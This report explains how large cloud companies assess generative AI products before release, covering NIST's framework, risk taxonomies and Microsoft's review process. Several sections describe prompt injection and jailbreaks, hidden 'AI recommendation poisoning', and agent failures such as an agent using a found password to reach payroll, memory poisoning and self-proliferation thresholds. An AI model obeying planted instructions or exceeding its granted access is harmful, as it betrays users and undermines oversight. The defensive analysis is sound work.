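# How large cloud companies assess the risks of generative AI products before release

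## What is a risk assessment of a generative AI product?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content in reply to a request. Much of it reaches businesses and the public through large cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. These companies say their staff should carry out a risk assessment before a new generative product is released. Staff work out what harm the product could cause, judge how likely and serious that harm is, and decide what to do about it. The company then checks, in a pre-release review, that they did this work and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

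The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the field's usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Frequent minor harms can therefore deserve attention as well as rare disasters. The harm can also fall on people who don't use the product, such as someone whose face appears in a faked photograph. NIST warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely because some failures are unavoidable, so an assessment normally ends with a decision about how much risk to accept.

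### Model, platform service, application

A risk assessment often covers only part of a finished product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* divides the company's AI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is the model, the trained system that turns a request into an output. The middle layer is the platform service, which programmers use to build and run their own AI software. The top layer is the application, the finished product that people use.

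One Microsoft product line involves a model, a platform service and an application. The model, MAI-Image-2, launched in spring 2026 and makes pictures from written descriptions. Business customers can build it into their own software through Foundry, Microsoft's platform service. The public can use it in an application called Bing Image Creator.

Microsoft describes different work at each layer. The model's developers removed violent images and images of child sexual abuse from the training data. They had tested the previous version, MAI-Image-1, with every external filter switched off and found that hostile prompts could make it produce some harmful images. Microsoft cannot know in advance what each customer will build on Foundry, so staff ran central evaluations before the public preview and added classifiers, which sort requests and images into allowed and disallowed. They knew the setting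 for consumer applications, so they went further there, writing standing instructions to steer the model in doubtful cases and using automated judges to check the finished images.

An application can be dangerous even if the model it uses is safe. One general-purpose model that handles text and images could power an image tool, a health assistant and an email agent. Microsoft has assessed a product of each kind, though these products may not share a model, and its teams had quite different concerns about each.

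For the image models, the main concerns were explicit violence, nudity and child safety. In Copilot Health, an application where people ask health questions and share medical records and readings from wearable devices, even a polite, well-written answer can cause harm. The team singled out answers with no credible medical source and answers given without enough context. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about mild calf pain and does not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot, so a factually correct reply about muscle strain could be the wrong one for that user.

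The email agent, Copilot Cowork, can cause harm through what it does as well as what it writes, because it sends messages and schedules meetings on the user's behalf. A stranger could hide an instruction in an incoming document to make Cowork act against the user, an attack called prompt injection. The reviewers also listed jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safety rules), harmful content and inaccuracy.

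The other two companies reach the same conclusion. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, advises customers in an undated guide, *Learn how to assess the risk of AI systems*, to assess the particular use and the complete system, even though it is easier to start with a single model. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) links risk to both what a model can do and the form in which the company releases it.

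### Agents and safeguards

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, browsers or code. Microsoft treats agentic abilities as something that can appear anywhere in the stack, so agents do not form a fourth layer. For example, these abilities can appear in Fara-7B, a small model made for operating a computer, in the Foundry service for building agents, or in an application such as Cowork.

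A safeguard is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a content filter, a limit on permissions or a required human approval. Cowork has all three. It can access only data that its user can already access. According to Microsoft, it must also get the user's approval before it sends or changes content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. The protection from the approval step therefore depends on how broadly users word their requests.

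Some safeguards are themselves AI models. In Chrome, Google uses a second model to review each step its browsing agent proposes and block those that do not fit what the user wanted. Payments and social media posts need a person's confirmation. A second model can also make mistakes, which is a reason to test the whole product as well as its parts.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. Late in the testing of MAI-Image-1, the team found that the model sometimes added children to scenes when nobody had asked for them, such as scenes of people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures. Assessments typically require staff to judge, as this team did, which kind of error is worse.

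### Developers and deployers

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is one that puts it to use. One company can be both. An insurer that buys a ready-made chatbot for its website is a deployer. If the same insurer builds a claims assistant on Microsoft's Foundry, it becomes the developer of that application, while Microsoft remains the developer of the platform and perhaps of the model.

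Developers and deployers each see only part of the risk. NIST says that deployers may not realise their use carries dangers the developer never considered, and that developers may not be open about how they measured risk. Contracts and product terms partly settle who is responsible for what. Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for an entire finished product such as Copilot, but on its Azure AI platform it shares responsibility with the customer for designing, tuning and integrating models. Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, now has a chapter for each role. The deployer chapter, new in the latest rewrite, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft offers to its own employees or to outside users.

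### How it differs from a security or privacy review

Cloud companies reviewed their software for security and privacy long before generative AI. Security reviewers look for ways an attacker could break in, steal data or take control. Privacy reviewers check what personal data a product collects, who can see it and on what grounds.

The calf-pain answer would pass both reviews because nobody attacked the system, no data leaked, and the software worked as designed, but the user still got bad advice. Risk assessors have to consider how an AI product affects people in ordinary use, including the uses its developers intended. This requires knowledge that security engineers do not usually have. For Copilot Health, Microsoft brought in more than 250 licensed clinicians and members of the public to judge the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety.

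The reviews overlap, and agents have increased the overlap. Prompt injection is a security flaw, but the resulting harm may be a wrong payment or an embarrassing email. Microsoft has added new methods of threat modelling (a structured search for the ways a system could go wrong or be attacked) for agents to both its Responsible AI Standard and its Security Development Lifecycle, the security rules its engineers follow when they build software. Google's governance requirements for models also cover safety, privacy and security together, according to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025).

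### Govern, map, measure, manage

Both companies have organised their public accounts around the four functions of the NIST framework. Governing means setting the rules and deciding who is accountable for them. Mapping means identifying the risks of a particular system in its setting. Measuring means finding out how large those risks are and how well the safeguards work, and managing means acting on the results. NIST intends governing to apply to everything an organisation does with AI, while the other three functions can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life.

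Suppose a cloud company plans an assistant for small hotels that reads guests' emails, drafts replies and issues refunds. As part of the govern function, the company has already decided which uses it forbids, which need extra review and who can approve a launch. The team then maps the product's risks by listing the people it affects, such as guests, the night clerk and the owner, and what could go wrong. The assistant might invent a cancellation policy, or follow an instruction hidden in a guest's email to issue a full refund. To measure these risks, the team tests the assistant on thousands of made-up emails, counts the failures and asks colleagues to try to trick it. If 3% of the hidden instructions produce a refund, the team manages that risk by requiring the clerk to approve each refund and adding a filter for suspicious text, then runs the tests again. If a senior reviewer decides the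 remaining failures are tolerable, the company releases the assistant to twenty hotels first. When guests complain about a problem nobody foresaw, the team maps the risks again.

NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so a reviewer cannot use its framework to decide whether a measured risk is low enough. Two companies could follow all four of the framework's functions faithfully and release products of very different safety. Companies can also arrange the work as they like. Microsoft adds a separate release step, in which central teams check that product teams have dealt with the risks. Google used the four headings in 2025, but a year later it described its approach in seven layers, running from research to the forums that approve launches. When a company describes its process as aligned with NIST, readers learn roughly what kinds of work it does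 but very little about how strict it is.

NIST published the framework for voluntary use on January 26, 2023 and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On December 9, 2026, NIST released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI for "super intelligence"), which keeps the same four functions. The company reports from 2025 and 2026 all predate that draft.

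### Why older methods came under strain

According to Microsoft, assessors of earlier machine learning systems looked mainly at one model, its training data and one defined use. For example, a model that scores loan applications takes in a fixed set of fields and returns a number. Its developers can test it on past applications and compare its error rates for different groups of people.

A chatbot accepts anything a person can type, in any language, and often pictures and files. Testers can try only a sample of these inputs, and the people who later misuse the product will look for ones the testers missed.

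The outputs vary too, so the same request can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. If a product fails once in a thousand tries, a tester who runs a hundred independent trials has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. At that rate, a product that handles a million requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. When Microsoft staff reviewed more than 2,000 images generated by MAI-Image-2 by hand, they found a very small number that were potentially harmful. Further testing suggested that these occurred at random, with no pattern that the team could have fixed. Even if none of 2,000 independent images were harmful, that result would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 670.

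Companies now assemble applications that may combine several models, some of them from other companies, with search, stored memory of past conversations and tools that act on the outside world. Each part can pass its own test while the combination fails. For example, when a model that reliably follows instructions is combined with a tool that fetches web pages, the model may follow instructions written on any page it fetches. Microsoft acknowledges that evaluations of individual models and one-off assessments are less effective against such failures, and gives this as its reason for putting more work into monitoring after release.

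### What outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about these assessments comes from the companies that carry them out. Microsoft and Google publish regular reports on their AI governance, along with shorter documents on particular products, such as the Microsoft card that sets out the uses and limits of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The reports are good evidence of what procedures exist on paper but weaker evidence of results, partly because the companies choose the examples and partly because they leave out many numbers. In its case studies, Microsoft says the filters on MAI-Image-1 had "strong baseline performance" but gives no percentage, and reports that Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attack without stating what it was compared with.

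Companies also describe their own work in answers to a voluntary international questionnaire, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. Certification, by contrast, involves an outside auditor. Google has obtained certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers the management system, so a certificate doesn't show whether staff assessed a particular product well.

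Research papers and press reports depend less on what a company wants to show, though researchers and journalists usually see the released product and seldom the assessment behind it. Company researchers sometimes publish findings that are awkward for their employers. Microsoft, for example, reports that its researchers found serious weaknesses in common measures of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

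The companies almost never publish a completed internal assessment of a generative AI product. The nearest equivalent is a report that Google released with its Gemini 3 model. It describes how staff tested the model against the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities and why they judged it safe to deploy. But the report covers a model rather than a product, and only severe dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and large-scale manipulation. Microsoft has published a one-page case study and an application card for Copilot Cowork, an application that can send email in its user's name.

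## Which risks do the assessments cover?

Product teams usually start from a list of known risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers an international questionnaire, Google says its list helps staff see which risks matter for a particular launch and what might reduce them. Microsoft and Amazon have their own lists, and NIST publishes one that anyone can use. The choice of list matters because teams are unlikely to test for risks that aren't on it.

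### The four lists

The most detailed public list is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. This companion to the general framework deals only with generative AI and lists twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse. NIST included only risks for which evidence existed in July 2024, left out speculative dangers from more advanced future systems, and promised to add to the list later.

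In 2026, NIST was revising the general framework but still listed the 2024 profile on its web page as the document for generative AI. If NIST also applies the White House's instruction about misinformation, diversity and climate change to the profile, at least three of the twelve entries could change: those on information integrity, bias and the environment.

Google sorts its risks under safety, privacy and security, plus transparency and accountability. Transparency and accountability risks include unclear provenance, when people cannot tell where something came from, and a lack of explainability. Google also says that a 2023 paper, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, informed its pre-launch risk assessments. Its security staff use another list, from Curry and Beanish's *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, of 15 security risks such as data poisoning (tampering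 with the material a model learns from) and model theft.

*Responsible AI*, Amazon's guide for AWS customers, lists eight qualities a product should have, which it calls "dimensions": fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Controllability means having ways to monitor and steer the system. Veracity and robustness mean that the system gives correct outputs even when the input is unexpected or hostile.

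Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of legal and policy risks, which staff use in required risk assessments. The catalogue includes dozens of risks, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), but the company's description names only three categories: security, privacy and psychosocial risks. The Microsoft column below therefore also draws on the company's accounts of its tests and products. The matches between companies are approximate because they categorize risks differently.

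| NIST's risk | What it means | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Separate policy for advanced models | Separate policy for advanced models | Separate policy for advanced models |
| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | No separate heading | Veracity and robustness | Accuracy and reliability |
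| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm | Safety | Safety | Harmful content |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data | Privacy | Privacy and security | Privacy |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing power used | No separate heading | No dimension | Not stated |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse service for some groups, outputs that are too alike | No separate heading | Fairness | Fair representation of people |
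| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, treating software as a person | No separate heading | No dimension | Psychosocial risks |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction or feeds disinformation | Transparency and accountability, in part | Veracity and robustness, in part | Deepfakes and fraud |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on the AI system | Security | Privacy and security | Security |
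| Intellectual property | Copied works, exposed trade secrets | No separate heading | No dimension | Not stated |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes child sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent | Safety | Safety | Nudity, child safety |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | No separate heading | Governance | Component reviews |

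Explainability has no row because NIST treats it as a characteristic of trustworthy AI that various risks can damage. The distinction affects how easy assessment is. A reviewer can check whether a hotel's assistant has revealed a guest's address, but whether the assistant is transparent enough is a much vaguer question, and somebody first has to decide what would count as failing.

It is also unclear how far Amazon uses the eight dimensions to classify risks in its own models. In the international questionnaire, Amazon answered the question about classifying risks by pointing to a separate policy on severe dangers. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which focuses on its Nova models, does mention red teaming for safety, security, privacy, fairness and veracity. That list omits explainability, controllability, governance and transparency, perhaps because they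 are hard to test by attacking a model.

### Harmful content and child safety

All four lists, or the assessments built on them, cover the kind of failure that most people expect a safety review to catch, such as an image tool turning a photograph of a user's colleague into a fake nude. Google writes its content rules around areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information.

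Microsoft says its safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. The cases that reviewers found difficult were milder. They marked a few MAI-Image-2 pictures as potentially harmful, including one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The team considered such pictures ambiguous because whether they are innocent depends on who wanted them and why, which the image alone rarely shows.

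### False answers

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. This often produces true statements, but it can also produce false ones that sound just as confident. Most people call this "hallucination". NIST prefers "confabulation" and notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" because it treats software as if it were a person.

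NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The harm depends on the doctor believing the summary, so a team has to consider who will read the output and whether they are likely to check it. An invented detail in a bedtime story, for example, might do no harm.

Amazon gives correctness its own dimension. Correctness does not appear in Google's published headings, but Google does measure it. In November 2025, its researchers released the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of correctness tests that includes questions about images and long documents. The absence of a risk from a company's headings is therefore weak evidence that the company ignores it.

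### Unfair treatment

AWS illustrates fairness with a mortgage system, which should judge applicants on relevant financial criteria and not on discriminatory ones. A product can also be unfair without making decisions about anyone. If the hotel assistant interprets complaints correctly in English but often gets them wrong in Swahili, guests who write in Swahili get worse service.

Measuring this requires a baseline, and NIST acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. Suppose the assistant halves waiting times for English speakers and leaves them unchanged for everyone else. The gap between the groups has grown, but nobody is waiting longer. NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which the AI system leaves someone worse off than they would be without it. A team that tested only for this kind of harm would miss some inequalities that customers, or a court,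 might care about.

Teams sometimes deal with unfairness by ruling out a use. Microsoft says its email agent, Copilot Cowork, refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.

### Personal data and copied material

A model can memorise a private detail from its training data and repeat it to a stranger. An application can also reveal information from files it can access, such as another customer's booking. NIST also includes the risk that a system helps someone identify an anonymous person.

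Google forbids its models from revealing personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers. Amazon designs Nova to avoid answering requests for private information, and says that Bedrock, its service for building with models, never shares one customer's prompts with another. These measures address different problems, because a model that has memorised a phone number could reveal it even on a service that keeps customers' prompts separate.

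Generative AI products can also copy published work. For example, a user might ask for a children's story and get several pages of an existing one. The companies' responses to this risk mostly concern permission and liability. Google lets website owners opt out of having their sites used for AI training. Amazon offers customers uncapped indemnity against claims that the outputs of its generally available Nova models infringe someone's rights.

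To assess the risk of copying, a team would have to check a product's outputs against protected works. An opt-out affects what goes into the model and an indemnity affects who pays afterwards, so neither shows how often the product copies. Szczepanski (2026) notes in *Gemini*, an article for the French outlet Électron Libre, that Google's 2026 progress report takes no explicit position on copyright.

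### Prompt injection

Unlike a jailbreak, which usually comes from the user, a prompt injection often comes from a third party who places instructions in a web page, email or document that the system reads on the user's behalf. Microsoft calls this indirect form a cross-prompt injection attack.

The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material together, and has no fully reliable way to determine which to follow. Ordinary software separates commands from data more clearly. Developers can label outside material as untrusted, as Microsoft does with a technique called spotlighting, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

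The damage depends on what the product can do. A chatbot that only summarises pages might give a slanted summary, while an agent that can send email might forward a confidential file. Microsoft's researchers have described a less noticeable version, "AI recommendation poisoning", in which someone hides an instruction to the user's assistant behind a "summarize with AI" button. The instruction can be to favour a certain company in future recommendations, and the user may never find out.

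In 2025 people frequently reported prompt injection to Microsoft's security response centre. Reports increased, especially for coding assistants, and more of them involved instructions hidden in audio, images or QR codes, which a filter that examines only text would miss.

All four lists have a place for prompt injection under security, but it does not always fit well there. NIST's short definition of attacks on AI systems focuses on whether a system stays available and whether its training data, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay confidential and intact. An attacker could make an email agent send a contract to the wrong person without harming any of these.

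### Help with weapons and cyberattacks

One risk is that a model could give someone without scientific training the knowledge to make a weapon, such as a dangerous biological agent. In 2024 NIST cited research which found that language models offered minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine, but that research covered the models of the time, and newer ones are far more capable. NIST also noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment.

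Microsoft says that more capable models and agents have raised the risk of attackers rapidly finding critical flaws in software. This risk is hard to handle with a simple ban because the same ability helps defenders, and a security engineer might make exactly the same request as an attacker.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a separate policy for the dangers of their most advanced models. These policies set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The dangers covered differ by company. Amazon focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google said in 2025 that it evaluated its models for cyberattack skills, persuasion, child safety harms and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). It later added a threshold for harmful manipulation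 of users. Microsoft's policy also covers manipulation, along with loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop a system.

A model that was unusually good at manipulating people would concern reviewers at Google and Microsoft under their policies, but it would not fall within any of Amazon's three risk areas. NIST left loss of control off its 2024 list of risks because it excludes speculative ones.

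### Risks from agents

The largest additions since then are risks from agents. Microsoft now gives its engineers a structured method for finding four kinds of problem in agents, all of which could affect the hotel assistant: tool misuse, permission escalation, memory poisoning and cross-agent interference.

Tool misuse means that an agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, a hotel assistant that is allowed to issue refunds might refund every guest who mentions noise.

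Permission escalation means that an agent gets more access than its task requires. For example, an assistant might find its owner's password in an old email and use it to open the payroll system.

In memory poisoning, someone manipulates an AI system into storing false information in its memory. For example, a hotel guest might tell an assistant that the owner has promised her free upgrades for life. The assistant stores this as a fact, and six months later it gives her the best suite. The delay makes the cause hard to trace, because nothing in the latest conversation looks wrong.

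Cross-agent interference occurs when two or more agents disrupt each other's work. For example, a hotel's pricing agent might cut rates to fill empty rooms while another agent blocks those rooms for repairs. A team that tested each agent alone might miss this problem.

These four examples show why an agent needs a different assessment from a chatbot. The agent doesn't have to write anything offensive or false in any of them, so a reviewer who read only its messages could miss all four. The reviewer has to look at what the agent did, what it had access to and what it stored.

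Google also added agent risks in the second version of its Secure AI Framework, according to Curry and Beanish. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agent systems and asked for comments by December 18. The catalogue covers attacks, so it would include the overgenerous refunds only if somebody had tricked the assistant into making them.

Google researchers have also studied problems too large for any one product team. In September 2025 they examined what could happen when agents trade with one another at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. In December they considered networks of agents that can together do things none of them could do alone. A reviewer examining a single agent has no obvious way to test for this, and the researchers recommended safeguards for the whole network, including circuit breakers.

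### Emotional dependence and misplaced trust

Checking each reply for harmful content can miss harm that comes from a pattern of conversations. For example, someone who lives alone might talk every evening to a chatbot that remembers his day, asks kind questions and is always available, and after some months stop calling his friends.

The risks Microsoft calls psychosocial include emotional dependency and misplaced trust in what an AI system tells people. Microsoft regards children and other vulnerable users as especially exposed. NIST's 2024 list of risks already included emotional entanglement and over-reliance, as well as the opposite error of distrusting a system too much.

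Microsoft added the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers products that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation from one session to the next. Teams must use techniques that stop the product from behaving like a human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protection. In consumer products, Microsoft's measures include age limits, parental controls, and responses designed for users who talk about suicide or self-harm.

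The policy creates a conflict for teams because memory and personalisation are also selling points. Microsoft offers a version of its workplace Copilot that remembers users so that it can give more relevant replies. Removing the memory would reduce one risk but also make the product much less useful.

People can misplace their trust in AI without being emotionally attached to it. Nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot involve people assessing their own symptoms. Microsoft's research on office work found that people who used AI for a task reported less critical thinking. These self-reports do not prove that the workers' judgement got worse, but they suggest that a warning to "check the answer" may not achieve much.

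It is hard to say how well any of these rules work. Microsoft belongs to a task force that is still discussing how to define psychosocial risks and measure the effect of safeguards. The task force is run by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. Google supports research on relationships with AI and users' mental wellbeing, and reports that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. AWS does not have an assessment dimension for users' dependence on AI.

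### Jobs, the environment, market power and military customers

These lists mostly leave out some effects of AI products, such as job losses. NIST mentions labour markets and the creative economies, but as effects at the level of the "ecosystem", beyond any single system or organisation, and does not include them among its twelve risks. This makes some sense, because a team can count how often its assistant invents a refund policy more easily than it can estimate how many hotel clerks will lose their jobs after thousands of hotels buy similar products.

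Microsoft comes closest to assessing how individual products affect work. When its staff plan to use another company's AI application, they can choose to consider how it could shift workflows or roles. The stated purpose of this step is to spot changes in responsibility and reliance early, and it does not test for job losses. Microsoft also reports that its own web assistant for customers reduced the number of chats that needed human support, and it lists staged release, monitoring and links to sources among its precautions. In that account, Microsoft does not discuss what happened to the support staff's work.

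At Google, researchers and senior managers handle part of this subject. Google says its AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks and impacts of artificial general intelligence. The council may be a sensible place to discuss employment, but its work is far removed from the launch of a particular product.

NIST's list includes the environment, but neither Google's taxonomy nor Amazon's has a category for it. All three companies publish company-wide sustainability reports, which probably include the electricity their models use, but a reviewer can't use those totals to judge whether one new feature is worth the power it uses.

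None of the lists has an entry for market concentration. The closest is NIST's concern about "algorithmic monocultures". For example, if many employers screen applicants with the same model, one flaw in it could lead them all to reject the same person. This risk comes from shared reliance on a model and could arise even if its supplier made no money. It doesn't address whether a product gives Microsoft, Google or Amazon too much power over its customers, which the company's own reviewers are badly placed to judge.

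The assessments have no entry for military customers either. Microsoft could still give a military product extra scrutiny as a sensitive use, because its criteria concern effects such as physical injury and restrictions on human rights, whoever the customer is. Its examples are civilian: access to healthcare, safety alerts in factories, and cameras in public places. The company also commissioned human rights impact assessments of AI in 2018 and of generative AI in 2024, but these covered the technology broadly and cannot replace a review of how a particular army intends to use a particular product.

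## How does Microsoft review a release?

A Microsoft team that wants to release a generative AI product first answers a few factual questions about it in an internal tool, which selects the rules that apply. The team then looks for risks, tests the product and adds safeguards. Specialists in responsible AI review the results and can ask for more work before the launch. Products that could seriously affect someone's life also go to a separate group of reviewers.

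Microsoft publishes more about its process than Google or Amazon, but nearly all the detail comes from the company's own reports. Outside auditors have certified that its management of several AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Health, meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems.

### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote the first version of its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and published a revision in 2022. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI. Over the next two years, staff issued separate guidance on products that handle images and sound, remember their users, operate a computer or act with growing independence.

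By 2026, Microsoft had rebuilt the Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, and staff analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to check whether its structure would still work as regulation changed. The rules now come in two types. Core requirements apply whether a team is building a model, a platform service or an application. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents, the most advanced models, or products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users.

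If Microsoft itself were building the hotel assistant that answers guests' emails and issues refunds, the team would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. If Microsoft later let guests chat freely with the assistant and had it remember them between stays, the team would probably also have to meet the rules on sensitive interactions.

This structure lets staff add rules for a new kind of product without rewriting the whole Standard, but somebody still has to notice that the product is new in a way that matters. Microsoft started an Emerging Technologies programme for this purpose in 2025. Its staff study abilities such as memory and computer use, and advise product teams before the company has a formal policy.

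In the 2026 report, Microsoft describes the structure of the new Standard but does not reproduce its requirements, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the rules are stricter than those of 2022.

### The intake questions

The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has any abilities or uses that call for extra assessment. The intake questions help with this, and Microsoft says they are few and factual so that employees without expertise in AI risk can answer them. The tool then directs each team to the requirements that fit its product's risk level.

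Factual questions make sense here because people answer them more consistently than questions of judgment. Two engineers will probably agree on whether an assistant can send email but may disagree on whether it is "high-risk".

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes how the company used such questions to find out whether its systems could involve practices banned by the EU's AI Act, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits. Microsoft staff wrote the questions and sent them to engineering teams. Experts read the replies and contacted teams whose answers were unclear. The questions are now part of the central tool, so teams working on new systems can answer them too.

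A team's own answers help determine how closely others examine its product, which is a weakness because the team might misunderstand a question, add a feature after answering, or prefer a lighter review. Microsoft says it has introduced quality control to check that each assessment fits the release, but it does not say how many answers staff check or how often they find mistakes.

Microsoft launched a central tool in 2024 to bring the requirements of its Responsible AI Standard into one place. Since September 2024, a dashboard has shown which parts of the company use the tool and which requirements teams have completed. Managers can use the dashboard to spot a missing test, but the work behind a completed requirement may still be poor, which is one reason to have human reviewers.

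### Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses

In its April 2025 answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, Microsoft defined three categories of AI use that need special handling whatever the product.

A restricted use is one that Microsoft limits or forbids. The Office of Responsible AI, which manages the company's AI rules centrally, keeps a list of these uses and updates it periodically. For instance, to prepare for the EU's bans on certain AI practices, Microsoft added restricted uses so that its staff would not design or deploy systems for those practices.

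An unsupported use is one that customers might foreseeably make of a product even though the team did not design or test it for that purpose, or Microsoft advises against it. For example, a hotel owner might ask an assistant built for email which clerk to dismiss. Microsoft gives teams guidance on considering such uses in the impact assessment, the form in which they record a system's purpose and possible harms.

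Sensitive uses can go ahead, but only after extra review. According to Microsoft's first transparency report, from May 2024, employees must report a system if its reasonably foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- Have a major effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
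- Restrict or undermine someone's human rights. The example is a camera system in a public space that could limit people's right to assemble.

Because misuse counts, a team can't avoid the review by saying that it intended only harmless uses.

None of these criteria mentions agents, yet agents make up a large share of recent cases, and Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork qualified because of its agentic abilities. Reviewers may reason that software acting on someone's behalf could foreseeably cause one of the listed harms, or they may also use the programme to examine products because they are new. Microsoft does not explain which, so it is hard to predict from the criteria alone which products they will review.

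### Who does what

Responsibility for a release runs from the product team to the board of directors. The table combines the descriptions in Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 reports.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Product team | Answers the intake questions, looks for risks, tests the product, adds safeguards and submits the results |
| Responsible AI champions | Help teams in their own part of the company apply the Standard and prepare for review |
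| Division leads | Run the process in their division and keep its vice president informed |
| Responsible AI vice presidents | Answer for their group's compliance and sit on the Responsible AI Council |
| Office of Responsible AI | Leads the writing of policy, advises on legal requirements and runs the sensitive-use programme |
| Sensitive Uses Panel | Advises on complex cases, with experts in human rights, social science, privacy and security |
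| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the whole programme at quarterly meetings |
| Board committee on environmental, social and public policy | Receives regular reports on progress and gives guidance |

Champions work inside the product groups, so they know the products well, but their colleagues and managers usually want to launch. The vice presidents are in a similar position, because each is responsible for the compliance of a group that also has products to sell. The Office of Responsible AI is further removed from a launch, as is the AI Red Team, which tests the highest-risk products independently of the teams that build them.

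Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council. The Council cannot examine each release at a quarterly meeting because more than 600 generative AI cases arrive in an average quarter. Microsoft describes the Council's job as overseeing the company's progress on its commitments.

### What reviewers can require

For an ordinary generative AI release, senior experts review the product team's test results and safeguards, and can recommend or require changes. If they find gaps, they work out next steps with the team and its leaders, according to Microsoft's 2024 account. As the number of cases grew that year, the company built a wider network of employees, including champions, to prepare teams before they met the experts.

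Requirements from a sensitive-use review often go beyond the Standard. Microsoft gives the example of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main concern was that a draft might not match the findings in the report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team designed the feature to stay off until a radiologist asks for it. The draft also can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and signed it.

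Microsoft first tried the tool with more than 100 radiologists, who produced 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. More than a quarter of the drafts needed larger changes or went unused, which supports the decision to require a signature. These figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy, and a busy radiologist could accept a draft with a mistake in it.

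Reviewers also see problems that recur across products. In 2023 they noticed that chatbots sometimes gave realistic but false answers to questions outside their source material. A chatbot built to explain workplace benefits, for example, might make something up about an employee's performance. The reviewers' remedies included limiting which questions a chatbot answers and keeping private data separate.

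### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's email and calendar agent, went through a sensitive-use review. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including prompt injection and inaccurate work. The product team then built its own tests of whether Cowork avoided harmful output, resisted attacks, kept to its task and based its work on relevant material.

The team added several safeguards to those Microsoft 365 already had. Cowork warns users when it detects a possible injection attempt, and it marks its output so that recipients know AI helped produce it.

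Microsoft describes the approval step inconsistently. In a general passage on agents, the company says Cowork requires explicit approval for sensitive actions, but omits the exception for permission given in the user's first instructions.

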